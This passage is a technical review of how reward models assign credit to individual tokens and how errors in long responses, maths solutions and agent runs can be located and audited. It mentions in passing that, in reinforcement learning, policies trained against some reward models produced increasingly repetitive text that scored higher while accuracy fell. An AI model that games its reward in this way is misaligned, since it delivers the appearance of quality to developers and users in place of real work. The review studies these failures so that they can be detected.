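The plain gradient method did no better than giving every token equal credit. Using differences between early scores did much worse, which might be expected if scores are largely incoherent before the end of a response, as Nikulkov found.

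When Hu and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights among each response's tokens, the advantage over equal credit disappeared. This is the best evidence here that position matters. So the gradients of a scalar reward model, combined with the chatbot's probabilities, contain some useful information about individual tokens. The gain was much smaller for a Qwen3 chatbot already tuned to follow instructions, whose AlpacaEval win rate rose only from 72.8% to 73.7%.

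In two of the examples, the weights add extra suppression to a wrong word. The word is "Google" in a response that names Google as a search engine although the clues are insufficient, and "water" in a response that lists rainforest rain as "Tap water". Hu and colleagues chose these examples and don't report how often the highest weight falls on an error.

### The attention hacking study

Zang used attention to diagnose a reward model's mistakes rather than to assign credit. The model was the HH-RLHF reward model from the masking experiment, based on Llama 3 8B. Zang divided each test input, prompt and response together, into ten equal stages. Attention grew fairly steadily across the stages when the model ranked a pair correctly, but rose abruptly in the late stages when it ranked a pair wrongly. Zang calls this misallocation "attention hacking" and concludes that a model fails when it focuses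 on the end and loses the earlier meaning.

Accuracy held until the mask covered 80% of the input, which seemed to support this. Another weakness, according to Zang, is that a reward model reads the chosen and rejected responses separately, so it can't compare their words directly.

The proposed remedy, interaction distillation, uses a second model as a teacher. The teacher, DeBERTa, is a much smaller model in which every token can attend to every other, both before and after it. It reads the chosen and rejected inputs as one text. During training, Zang computes what the reward model's attention would look like without its causal mask and across both responses, and adds a penalty for differing from the teacher:

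L = L_BT + η · L_ID

L_BT is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, L_ID measures the distance between the two models' attention patterns in the last layer, and η sets the weight of L_ID. Training takes about 5% longer per batch, and scoring requires no extra computation.

GPT-4o judged responses from chatbots trained with the new reward model against responses from chatbots trained with a standard one. Excluding ties, the chatbots trained with the new model won 60.7% of comparisons on helpfulness, 65.6% on harmlessness and 62.0% on summaries. Average accuracy over six categories from two reward-model benchmarks rose from 64.8% to 68.1%, with the largest gain in reasoning, from 61.4% to 67.2%. The best competing method reached 66.9%.

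### Does the causal mask explain the late attention?

Zang attributes the late focus to causal attention, although causal attention lets the last token attend to the whole input. The remedy is further evidence against this explanation, because it improved the reward model by changing only the training. The improved model still uses a causal mask and reads one response at a time when it scores, so the mask cannot have made good judgments impossible.

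Results with different teachers also suggest that what a teacher has learned about comparing sentences matters at least as much as the direction of its attention. DeBERTa has two-way attention with or without fine-tuning on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs labeled by whether one follows from the other. A reward model trained with the fine-tuned teacher averaged 58.1% on one of the benchmarks, but one trained with the untuned teacher averaged 56.5%, about the same as the standard model's 56.7%. The untuned teacher still helped in the chatbot comparisons, though less than the fine-tuned one.

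Both inputs in an HH-RLHF pair begin with the same conversation, which may explain the masking result. If that conversation takes up 60% of an input, masking the first 80% still leaves half the reply, which may be enough to rank the pair.

Replies in HH-RLHF are also short, so the "late" part of an input may be only a few dozen words. The study therefore provides little evidence about an error 450 tokens before the end of an answer. A better test would leave the prompt intact, divide only the response into stages, and mask one stage at a time in responses of several lengths.

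The late attention spikes are also only correlated with the mistakes. Pairs that are hard to rank might produce both. Researchers could test whether the spikes cause the mistakes by reducing that attention in misjudged pairs and checking whether the ranking improves.

### Testing whether the credit is right

A method can fail because its credits don't match what the reward model does, or because they match a reward model whose score doesn't reflect the error. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, measure how well credits match the behavior of ordinary language models. They remove the passages with the highest credit and record how far the probability of the model's output falls. They also remove random sets of passages, predict the effect of each removal by adding up credits, and compute Spearman's correlation between the predicted and actual effects.

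Averaging attention over all layers and heads often gave quite inaccurate results. But when Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned a separate weight for each head from a set of removals, the credits were about as reliable as those from methods that repeat the removals for every new text. The same approach could be tried on a reward model, with the score in place of the probability. However, the correlation depends only on the order of the effects. In the example of the repeated dose, a credit of −0.2 per sentence and a credit of −1.0 per sentence would both order the four versions of the answer correctly and get a perfect correlation.

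Testing whether token values identify real errors requires known mistakes. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) reports two such tests on a critic that gives a value at every token but was trained with only one reward per response. The first checks whether the lowest-valued token in each failed response is actually wrong. The second corrupts one token of a correct solution and measures how the values change at every position. The critic responded to local changes, but according to the paper, this doesn't make its values a full explanation of which tokens deserve credit.

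As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether attribution finds planted errors in long responses scored by a scalar reward model. The pairs from the needle test would suit such a test, with the harmless copies as controls. In a 40-sentence answer, a random guess would pick the faulty sentence 2.5% of the time.

Researchers would also need to know the difference in score between the two copies. If the error lowers the score by 2 points and a method attributes none of that drop to the false sentence, the method has failed. If the two copies score the same, an accurate method should treat the false sentence like its harmless counterpart, so the method would not help someone find the wrong dose.

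## What changes when the score is pooled from more tokens

In a standard reward model, the wrong dose at token 450 can lower the score only by changing the last token's hidden state. Some developers instead combine the hidden states of many tokens using a rule called pooling, so hidden states in the middle of a response can affect the score directly.

### The pooling rules

Suppose a response has T tokens, with hidden states h_1 to h_T after the last layer. Pooling turns them into one vector, z, and the reward head computes the score from z. Last-token pooling ignores every state but one:

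z = h_T

Mean pooling gives every token the same weight:

z = (h_1 + h_2 + … + h_T) / T

Attention pooling learns which tokens to weight more heavily:

z = Σ β_t · h_t, where β_t = exp(a · h_t) / Σ exp(a · h_j)

Here a is a learned vector, and the weights β_t sum to one. This weighting is simpler than the attention inside the network's layers, because it uses the same vector a to score every token of every response. Max pooling, a less common rule, sets each entry of z to the highest value that any token has for that entry.

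With a linear reward head, a mean-pooled score is the average of the values that the head would give at each token. Zhang, Hong and Yu's model averages its token scores in this way. Such a score splits exactly into one term per token, but the term for token 450 doesn't measure the effect of the text there, because that token's state also reflects earlier text and later states may reflect the dose.

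### How much pooling dilutes an error

If the score is a mean over all tokens, a 40-token error in a 2,000-token response has 2% of the weight. If the error lowers the head's value by 5 points at each of those 40 tokens and changes nothing else, the score falls by 0.1 points. To lower the score by 1 point, the error would have to lower the value by 50 points at each of the 40 tokens.

Later hidden states may also reflect the error, since later tokens can attend to it. If the error starts at token 1,001, 960 tokens follow it. If the value at each of those falls by 1 point, the score drops by another 0.48. A small drop across the rest of the response can therefore lower the score more than a large drop at the error itself.

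Mean pooling could bias the score towards early errors, the reverse of the late bias that Huang, He and colleagues found in the Skywork model. In a 2,000-token response, an error that starts at token 201 can change 90% of the states in the average, but one in the last 40 tokens can change at most 2%.

Attention pooling can avoid the dilution if the vector a gives high ratings to the error's tokens. If their ratings are 2 points above those of the other tokens, the 40 tokens get 13% of the weight, and if the lead is 3.9 points, they get half. But a wrong dose gets extra weight only if its hidden states already differ from those of a right one, or if the model weights all doses heavily.

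Max pooling keeps a strong signal at full strength even if it occurs at only one token. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared pooling rules for detecting environmental, social and governance topics in text. Last-token pooling worked best for environmental topics, the easiest of the three, and max pooling worked best for the other two, possibly because it preserves signals that occur at only a few tokens. But max pooling also preserves outliers.

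### Last-token and mean pooling in matched reward models

Miao, Liang and Du (2026), in *AdaJudge*, argue that last-token pooling catches a wrong conclusion but often misses earlier flaws. Mean pooling, they say, captures qualities that run through a whole response but dilutes local evidence. They trained reward models from three chatbots on about 40,500 human-labeled preference pairs from the HelpSteer3 dataset. For each chatbot, one model used last-token pooling and another used mean pooling, with the same data, loss and type of reward head.

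They tested the models on two benchmarks. JudgeBench pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one. For each prompt, RM-Bench has a better and a worse response in each of three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The better response has the plainer style in "hard" comparisons, the more elaborate style in "easy" ones, and the same style as the worse response in "normal" ones. The table shows accuracy in percent, with AdaJudge, the researchers' own design, in the third row for each chatbot.

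| Starting model | Pooling | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | JudgeBench overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | Last token | 79.1 | 60.2 | 34.7 | 58.0 | 55.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Mean | 79.4 | 55.3 | 29.4 | 54.7 | 55.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | AdaJudge | 92.2 | 66.0 | 21.1 | 59.8 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Last token | 93.6 | 74.3 | 35.0 | 67.6 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | Mean | 91.5 | 75.3 | 41.4 | 69.4 | 64.0 |
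| Qwen3-4B | AdaJudge | 91.9 | 76.7 | 43.7 | 70.8 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Last token | 93.1 | 73.9 | 34.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Mean | 86.0 | 72.2 | 43.6 | 67.3 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | AdaJudge | 93.5 | 76.8 | 43.0 | 71.1 | 66.0 |

Neither last-token pooling nor mean pooling was consistently better. On RM-Bench, last-token pooling was better for Phi-3.5, mean pooling was better for Qwen3-4B, and the two tied for Qwen3-8B. The JudgeBench scores are consistent with a set of 350 pairs, so the differences there are only two pairs for Phi-3.5, six for Qwen3-4B and one for Qwen3-8B.

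The two pooling methods tie overall for Qwen3-8B but differ widely on hard comparisons, where mean pooling scored 43.6% and last-token pooling 34.8%. Miao and colleagues take the lower score as a sign that last-token pooling misses subtle errors spread through a response. But the easy, normal and hard comparisons all use the same six responses, so the errors are equally subtle in all three and only the styles differ. A score below 50% on hard comparisons means the model usually rates the more elaborate response higher even though it is worse.

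Mean pooling gained 8.8 points on hard comparisons and lost 7.1 on easy ones, which suggests that it weakened the model's preference for elaborate responses without making it better at detecting errors. On normal comparisons, which test error detection more directly, last-token pooling led by 1.7 points for Qwen3-8B and 4.9 for Phi-3.5, while mean pooling led by 1.0 for Qwen3-4B. The effect on style isn't consistent either, since mean pooling hurt Phi-3.5 on hard comparisons.

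The mean-pooled models also averaged over the prompt. If a 500-token prompt comes before the 2,000-token response, the weight of a 40-token error falls from 2% to 1.6%. The prompt's states are the same for both responses in a pair, so they can't help separate the two. An average over the response alone might have done better.

### AdaJudge's learned mixture

AdaJudge uses last-token, mean and attention pooling together. Each pooled vector has its own small network that turns it into a score, and the final score is a weighted average:

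r = π_L · s_L + π_M · s_M + π_A · s_A

For each input, the model's router uses the three pooled vectors and an average over the prompt to set the weights π, which sum to one. AdaJudge also passes the hidden states through two or three extra transformer layers before pooling them.

On RM-Bench, AdaJudge beat the better of the two simple rules by 1.8 points for Phi-3.5, 1.4 for Qwen3-4B and 3.8 for Qwen3-8B, and on JudgeBench by 2.0 to 3.7 points. The Qwen3-8B version also scored slightly higher on RM-Bench than a 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model (71.1% against 70.5%). But for Phi-3.5, accuracy rose to 92.2% on easy comparisons and fell to 21.1% on hard ones, so part of the gain came from a stronger preference for elaborate responses.

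The additional layers make it hard to attribute these gains to pooling, because their attention can move information between tokens again before pooling. Results for Qwen3-4B with and without these layers help separate their effect from that of pooling.

| Pooling | Additional layers | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | No | 69.4 | 64.0 |
| AdaJudge's mixture | No | 69.8 | 62.6 |
| Mean | Yes | 67.4 | 64.3 |
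| Attention | Yes | 69.5 | 65.1 |
| AdaJudge's mixture | Yes | 70.8 | 66.0 |

Without the additional layers, the mixture scored about the same as plain averaging on RM-Bench and slightly lower on JudgeBench. Adding the layers to plain averaging lowered its RM-Bench score by 2 points. Only the mixture and layers together clearly beat plain averaging on both benchmarks. Miao and colleagues report one result for each setting, so differences of about a point could be due to chance.

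The additional layers also changed which pooling rule did better on which task. On safety, mean pooling beat last-token pooling without the layers (85.8% to 80.8%) but did worse with them (77.0% to 84.7%). With the layers, mean pooling led on maths. Miao and colleagues suggest that the layers spread evidence about the reasoning across more tokens. If so, the best pooling rule for a task depends on how the network has spread the evidence as well as on where it appears in the text.

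The router's average weights seem to indicate where the evidence is. The router gave attention pooling more weight on code and maths, shifted towards mean pooling on safety, and gave last-token pooling relatively little weight in every domain. Miao and colleagues conclude that the last token alone is generally not enough once a model can use richer evidence from other tokens.

But a score with a small weight can still contribute a lot, because the three scores can have different scales. If the last-token score differs by 10 points between two responses and has a weight of 0.1, it adds 1 point to the gap. If the mean-pooled score differs by 1 point and has a weight of 0.6, it adds only 0.6 points. The last token also attends to the whole response, so its state may contain much of the same information as the other two vectors. Removing each score in turn and measuring the change in accuracy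 would show how much the model depends on it.

### Other comparisons with retraining

A larger ablation found almost no difference between representing an answer by its last token and by the mean of its tokens. In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a reward model that reads several answers to a question about an image or video in one pass and gives each its own score. They retrained it on 73,000 examples with different ways of representing an answer and averaged its accuracy over six benchmarks. The average was 64.8% with the last token and 64.6% with the mean. Changing the reward head's activation function from SiLU to ReLU made more difference, lowering the average by 0.8 points.

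Combining an answer's first and last tokens gave 62.7% to 63.4%. This is unsurprising, because under causal attention the first token's state contains nothing about the rest of the answer. Unlike a standard reward model, Yang and colleagues' design lets later answers attend to earlier ones, so the second answer's states may already contain a comparison with the first.

*Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023), an early reward-model study, favoured the last token more clearly. It trained LLaMA-7B on HH-RLHF with four pooling rules and tracked test accuracy during training. The last token of the text did best throughout, and max pooling did worst. Reading the end-of-sequence token that follows the text was clearly worse than reading the last token. The study suggests that LLaMA had not learned to use an end-of-sequence token before this training, and that the training set, with fewer than 200,000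 preference pairs, was too small to teach it.

*Scaling Multilingual Semantic Search in Uber Eats Delivery* (2026) found the opposite when it compared pooling rules for a search engine. The top result was right in 18.1% of searches with the end-of-sequence token, 3.0% with the last word and 2.1% with the average. The study attributes this to the starting model's training, which had made the end-of-sequence token a summary of the text. It adds that averaging "dilutes salient fields" with separators and standard text.

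Differences are also small in text classification. Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, sorted patents into categories with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, training small added sets of weights along with the classifier. They ran each experiment with four random seeds. On one dataset, mean pooling had an F1 score of 0.864 and last-token pooling 0.853. On the other, last-token pooling scored 0.866 and mean pooling 0.851. Max pooling scored lower than both on each dataset.

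Their fourth rule, a learnable token placed before the text, scored 0.301 on one dataset and zero on the other. They suggest that training was too short for a new token to collect enough information. A simpler explanation is that, with causal attention, a token at the start has the same hidden state for every patent, however long training lasts.

### Pooling from networks that don't adapt

If researchers freeze the language model and train only the reward head that follows it, the model can't rearrange its information to suit the pooling rule. *IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats and colleagues, 2026) used this setup for a reward model that grades reviewers' questions about scientific papers. Human experts had marked 572 question-paper pairs for effort, evidence and grounding (whether the question refers to the paper's actual content). The researchers froze a 20-billion-parameter language model and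 trained a small transformer as the reward head for each criterion.

Average accuracy was 69% without pooling, 72% with the last 50 tokens pooled, and 71% with the last 128. Most of the gain was in judging evidence, where pooling 50 tokens raised accuracy from 68% to 76%. When the language model was trained as well, the averages were 70%, 73% and 72%, so pooling still helped by about the same amount.

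These results suggest that tokens near the end contain information that is missing from the final token or harder to read there. The evidence is weak, though, because the test set was only part of the 572 pairs. Even with all 572, an accuracy of 70% on one criterion would have a margin of error of about 4 points. A window of 50 or 128 tokens also excludes the middle of a long response. In the 900-token answer, both windows begin long after the wrong dose, so the dose could still affect the score only through later tokens.

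*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules on three frozen language models, using passages of mostly 300 to 500 tokens. The task was to detect 17 properties of a text, such as academic tone or toxicity. Average AUROC was 0.770 for the mean, 0.764 for the last token and 0.748 for max pooling. The first token scored 0.502, about chance, as expected under causal attention, where it can't attend to later tokens. A rule Agarwal calls hierarchical pooling did best, at 0.780, and beat the last token by as much as 0.113 on some properties of medium difficulty.

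Many of these properties are spread across a whole passage, which favours averaging. A wrong dose is more like hedging or contrast, which depend on a few words. For these properties, Agarwal compared passages with copies that had the relevant words removed or replaced, much like the copies in a planted-error test. Every pooling rule did badly, and Agarwal concludes that the models don't represent these properties in a form that a linear probe can use.

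Average AUROC for hedging and contrast was about 0.41, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, which may instead be due to how the data was split. When two near-identical copies have opposite labels, and one is in the training data and the other in the test data, the probe tends to give the test copy the wrong label. Keeping both copies on the same side of the split would show whether the models really lack the information.

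Some comparisons show much larger gaps. In *Pool Me Wisely* (2025), classifiers of banking questions built on Llama 3 8B were right 45.1% of the time with last-token pooling and 87.6% with mean pooling. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 74.8% and 88.2%. Gaps this large suggest that the models had not learned to summarise the question at the last token. In Yousefiramandi and Cooney's experiments, where the network could adapt, the gap was at most 0.015.

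### Pooling attention patterns as well

The reward model in *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (Han, Shan and colleagues, 2026) scores a maths solution from the internal states of the chatbot that wrote it. It applies several attention-pooling rules to these states at once, each with its own learned weights, and combines the results with a summary of how the tokens attend to one another. It has about 46 million parameters and learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.

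With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 chatbot, the model ranked 78.6% of pairs correctly. When Han and colleagues shuffled the attention summaries, accuracy fell to 62.5%, which they take as evidence that the model uses the structure of the attention. But training had penalized the model for scoring shuffled or otherwise altered attention too highly. Without that penalty, accuracy was 76.4%, and shuffling lowered it by 0.3 points. Most of the model's accuracy therefore didn't require the attention patterns.

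In one example, tracing the learned weights back to tokens highlights algebraic steps in a correct solution and trial-and-error searching in an incorrect one. However, the states used here are the chatbot's own, and a separate reward model's states could differ.

### What equal accuracy can't show

When researchers retrain a model for each pooling rule, the network can learn to put evidence at whichever tokens the reward head uses. Suppose that, before training, evidence of the wrong dose exists only at token 450. With last-token pooling, the attention layers can learn to carry that evidence to the final token. With mean pooling, the model can learn to produce a very low value at token 450 or to copy the evidence to hundreds of later tokens. Both models might be equally accurate, and researchers couldn't tell from either result where the evidence was originally.

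Nikulkov's TCRM results have the same limit, because that method also retrains the whole network. Yang and colleagues' near-tie shows that either pooling rule can work for their model, but it doesn't show that an existing last-token model has the same information at every token.

Researchers could study an existing reward model by freezing it and training only a new pooling rule and reward head. If attention pooling then detected errors in the middle of a response that the original score missed, the information must have been present at some token. If it missed them too, the result would be harder to interpret, because nothing in standard training pushes the last layer to keep useful information at earlier tokens. Repeating the test on the states of earlier layers would help explain such a failure.

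### Varying the position of the error

None of these pooling comparisons varies the position of an error, so Miao and colleagues' own experiments don't test their claim that last-token pooling misses earlier flaws. Benchmark averages can't settle the question, because two models with the same overall accuracy could miss errors in different parts of a response.

To test this directly, researchers would train models that differ only in whether they use last-token, mean or attention pooling, then score the needle test's pairs with each. They would need to record the size of the score gap as well as the ranking, since a model could still rank a pair correctly when pooling has heavily diluted the error's effect on the score.

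For the mean-pooled model, the pattern of gaps would also indicate which tokens register the error. If only the error's own tokens do, the gap should be about the same wherever the error occurs and should halve when the response doubles in length. If all the later tokens register it too, the gap should be largest for errors near the beginning and shrink steadily towards the end. Adding harmless text after the error would then barely change the gap for an early error but would increase it for a late one, because a larger share of the averaged states would come after the error.

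## Checking a score against the middle of the response

A developer can check whether a score reflects the wrong dose at token 450 by correcting the dose and scoring the answer again. This doesn't require access to the reward model's hidden states. If the answer scores 1.8 with the wrong dose and 2.4 with the right one, the error lowers the score by 0.6 points.

### Matched edits

The 0.6-point change needs a baseline, because almost any edit shifts the score a little. The developer can reword the sentence about the dose 20 times without changing its meaning and record how far each version moves the score. If harmless rewordings often move it by 0.5 points, a change of 0.6 is weak evidence that the model is responding to the dose. If they rarely move it by more than 0.1, the model almost certainly is.

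The correction should keep the answer's length and style the same. Replacing one number with another does this, but adding a warning or explanation could raise the score for unrelated reasons. If the answer repeats the dose later, the developer should also test a version with every mention corrected.

One answer can't show whether a reward model missed an error because of its position, since a model that can't recognize a wrong dose will miss it anywhere. To tell these causes apart, the developer can move the same error through the response. This works well with answers made of self-contained items, such as a list of ten medicines with their doses. The developer puts the faulty item first, fifth or tenth, and makes a matched copy with the correct item in the same place. Subtracting the two scores at each position cancels any effect of reordering the list.

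If the error lowers the score at the end of the list but not in the middle, its position affects the score. If it never lowers the score, the model probably doesn't detect the error or gives it little weight, and patching by position would be wasted effort.

### How many pairs to test

Suppose a developer tests 200 pairs at one position and the reward model ranks 70% of them correctly. The margin of error is

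1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.064

or about 6 points. The true accuracy is then probably between 64% and 76%, which is clearly better than guessing. Halving the margin would take 800 pairs.

Comparing two positions is harder. If accuracy is 70% in the middle and 80% at the end, and the developer used a different set of 200 pairs for each, the margin of error on the 10-point difference is about 8 points. Using the same 200 pairs at both positions usually gives a smaller margin, because only pairs with different results at the two positions affect the comparison. If the model is right only at the end for 30 pairs and only in the middle for 10, the difference is still 10 points, but the margin falls to 6.

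Five positions give ten pairwise comparisons, and one of them may look significant by chance. It's safer to choose one comparison in advance, such as the middle position against the average of the first and last.

The developer should also record how far the score falls. If the error lowers it by 0.3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, then 200 pairs give a margin of error of 0.2 points, so the drop is real. It may still not matter, because if the best two candidates for a prompt typically differ by 0.8 points, a 0.3-point drop will seldom change which one best-of-n selection keeps.

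Testing 200 pairs at five positions takes 2,000 scorings. Most of the work is writing the edits and checking that exactly one version of each pair is wrong. A pass shows that the score responds to this kind of error at these positions. It doesn't guarantee the same response to other kinds of error, or to natural mistakes that affect the text after them.

### Rewriting twice

Correcting some errors takes more than changing a number. If an answer draws the wrong conclusion from a clinical trial, the whole paragraph may need rewriting, and developers often use a language model for this. The language model may also fix typos or change the tone, and the reward model's score may change because of those edits rather than the correction.

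Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, propose rewriting the text twice. For a response that has some property, such as a positive tone, the first rewrite removes the property and the second restores it. The estimated effect is

effect = r(second rewrite) − r(first rewrite)

averaged over many responses. The original's score drops out. Both remaining texts have been through the rewriter, so side effects such as corrected typos should appear in both and cancel.

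One of their tests measured the effect of something a reward model should ignore, whether a film review starts with a vowel. The researchers added typos only to reviews that did. In one example, the original scored −7.6. GPT-4o's first rewrite, which started with a consonant, scored −5.6, and so did its second, which started with a vowel again. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect. Across the full set of reviews, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the estimate from one rewrite moved further away from zero as they added more.

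Reber and colleagues then examined several leading reward models and found that comparing average scores for long and short responses made length look much more important than the double rewrite did. They suggest that much of the reported "length bias" of reward models may come from this kind of comparison. The comparison also overstated the effects of complexity and helpfulness and understated the effect of sentiment.

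The method assumes that the side effects of a rewrite don't depend on its direction, and that they add to the score without interacting with the property under test. The first assumption could easily fail for factual errors. A model asked to correct a wrong conclusion may also correct other mistakes, which it is unlikely to do when asked to insert a wrong conclusion. The side effects would then make the error appear to lower the score more than it does. Limiting the rewriter to one paragraph and comparing the rest of the text word by word would reduce this risk.

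The method is cheap, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60. But the side effects of rewriting cancel only on average, so the method is better for auditing a reward model than for checking one answer's score. The researchers also acknowledge that judging the quality of the rewrites is subjective.

### Locating the first error

Edits test errors that the developer already knows about. To find unknown ones, developers can use a process reward model.

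People can label the steps that such a model learns from, but this is expensive. A cheaper method has a chatbot finish the solution many times from the end of each step, and labels the step with the share of attempts that reach the reference answer. If six of eight attempts succeed, the label is 0.75. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that these labels remain tied to the final answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) warns that they conflate judging whether the current step is correct with predicting whether the solution will succeed.

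*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the standard test of whether a model can find errors within a solution. It has 3,400 maths solutions written by 12 language models, and the model being tested must name the first wrong step in each or conclude that there is none. The test covers only the first error because later steps are hard to classify. If a solution wrongly finds that x = 2, the algebra that follows may be valid but still lead to a wrong answer.

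Experts with doctoral-level mathematical training marked the errors. At least three read each solution, and the researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions because too few annotators agreed. The main measure is an F1 score:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

Here a is the share of faulty solutions in which the model correctly identifies the faulty step, and b is the share of correct solutions that it accepts. A model that accepts everything has b = 100% but a = 0%, so its F1 is zero. With a = 60% and b = 90%, the F1 is 72%.

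### Step labels and outcome labels

Nikulkov used ProcessBench to compare models trained on step labels with models trained only on outcomes. The table gives their F1 scores in percent. The first two models were trained on step labels. The others started from Llama 3.1 8B, and all but the last were trained on maths solutions labeled by their final answers.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
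|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 process model, 72B | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5 process model, 7B | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| TCRM, maths data | 68.9 | 47.7 | 34.8 | 28.3 | 44.9 |
| Implicit reward model, DPO loss | 72.1 | 46.0 | 28.0 | 26.7 | 43.2 |
| Implicit reward model, cross-entropy loss | 67.6 | 46.2 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 42.8 |
| Attention-based credit | 38.5 | 29.3 | 16.0 | 15.1 | 24.7 |
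| TCRM, general preference data | 30.1 | 24.6 | 21.3 | 18.0 | 23.5 |

Model size explains little of the lead at the top, since the 7-billion-parameter model scores 73.5. The quality of the step labels seems to matter more. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, two Llama models trained on labels estimated from repeated attempts averaged 28.4 and 26.6, below TCRM. Another 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on human labels, averaged 56.5. The starting models also differed, so the labels may not account for the whole gap. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also reports a very low F1 for a model trained on automatically generated step labels.

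The attention-based result and the 44.9 come from the same network, the TCRM model trained on maths. When Nikulkov replaced that model's own early scores with attention-based credit, the average fell by 20 points. The network held usable information about the errors, but the attention weights reflected it poorly.

To locate an error with TCRM, he compared the score at the end of each step with the score one step earlier and flagged the first large fall. He chose the threshold and the way of measuring the fall to maximise F1 on GSM8K, so the results in that column are slightly optimistic.

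In the last row, which matters most for ordinary reward models, TCRM trained on general preference pairs scored only 23.5 (the printed average is 23.7), even though a Llama model trained in this way could usually predict from half-finished responses which one people preferred. Predicting a preference early is evidently a different skill from locating a mistake.

### When a step score is only a forecast

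A model trained on outcomes learns to predict whether a solution will reach the right answer, and many solutions with a wrong step still do. Zheng and colleagues found a wrong step in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions that reached the right answer, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH.

Omni-MATH has 759 faulty solutions, of which 259 reach the right answer. A score that fell only when the final answer was going to be wrong could locate the error in at most the other 500. Even if it never flagged a correct solution, its F1 would be no higher than 79%.

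For the same reason, a step score can stay level at the wrong dose in the medical answer, or fall where nothing is wrong. A person still has to read the flagged passage, but that takes less time than reading the whole answer.

ProcessBench also provides little evidence about the middle of long texts, because its solutions average between five and nine steps and a large share of the first errors come in the first few. General language models already did well on it in 2024, when OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 87.9 as a critic.

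### Conditional reward modeling

A step score is more useful for checking a verdict if the verdict is built from the step scores. In Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025)'s *Linking Process to Outcome*, the reward model estimates h_t, the probability that a solution goes wrong at step t, given that it hasn't gone wrong before. The score of the whole solution is the probability that it never goes wrong:

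S = (1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_T)

Suppose a five-step solution has h values of 0.02, 0.02, 0.60, 0.05 and 0.05. The product of the 1 − h_t terms is 0.35. Without the third step it would be 0.87, so this middle step accounts for most of the loss. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of per-step rewards, ln(1 − h_t), which are −0.92 for the third step and −0.02 for each of the first two.

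No factor in the product exceeds 1, so if the model detects an error in the middle, later steps can't cancel the penalty, however good they are. Length also lowers the score. A sound solution of 100 steps, each with an h of 0.01, scores 0.37, about the same as the five-step solution with a probable error.

Training uses the final answer and the position of the first error. For a correct solution, the loss is −ln S. For a wrong one whose first error is at step z, it is

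−ln(1 − S) − ln[h_z × (1 − h_1) × … × (1 − h_{z−1})]

The second term rewards the model for locating the error at the right step. When Zhang and colleagues removed it and trained on outcome labels alone, selecting the best of 128 solutions gave 38.2% accuracy on MATH500, compared with 56.6% for the full method. Using the error positions for only a tenth of the data raised accuracy to 47.6%.

When all the labels were used, the new method's lead in selection was small. An ordinary process reward model reached 54.6% and the best competing method 55.8%. The difference was larger in reinforcement learning without answer checking, where two competing reward models gave rising scores to increasingly repetitive text while accuracy on maths problems fell. The new method avoided this.

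These results show that the scores are useful for selection and training, but they don't measure how often the highest h falls on the actual mistake. The definition of going wrong is also narrow. A solution goes wrong only when it can no longer reach the right answer, so a false statement that it later corrects doesn't count, even though a reader of a medical answer may want to know about that statement.

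### Errors in long agent runs

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied longer texts, the records of AI agents that use tools to work through a task in many steps. Their benchmark, TRAVERSE, has 1,423 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, some of them 200 steps long. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each failed run.

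The end of a run is a poor place to look for failure. In about 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step was correct when judged by itself. The median first mistake came at step 14 in software runs and step 7 in computer-use runs, although a typical failed run in either group had more than 20 steps.

The researchers asked six leading language models to find the first mistake. The table gives the best result in each domain, in percent. The last column, calculated from the numbers of failed and successful runs, is the F1 for a judge that calls every run a failure.

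| Domain | Exact step found | F1 for detecting failure | F1 for flagging every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 26.8 | 69.9 | 67.5 |
| Computer use | 32.3 | 88.2 | 85.7 |
| Science | 63.2 | 80.0 | 54.3 |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that detecting a failure is much easier than locating it. The last column weakens that conclusion for the two domains with long runs, where the best judge barely beats one that reads nothing. The judges also erred in opposite directions. On software runs, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failures, but about two in five of the runs it flagged had not failed. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32% of the failures.

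The judges were often close. GPT-5.5 named the exact step in 21.9% of the failed software runs and came within three steps in 48.7%. Getting within three steps may be good enough for a developer who will read the surrounding text anyway. Stronger models have come out since, so judges may do better now.

Training on the annotations helped. Scout, a 4-billion-parameter verifier, raised the success rate on 89 computer tasks from 81.8% to 90.2% by choosing among several attempts at each task. The rate was 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose. On 500 software tasks, Scout reached 78.0% and the best of the larger verifiers reached 77.4%, a difference of three tasks.

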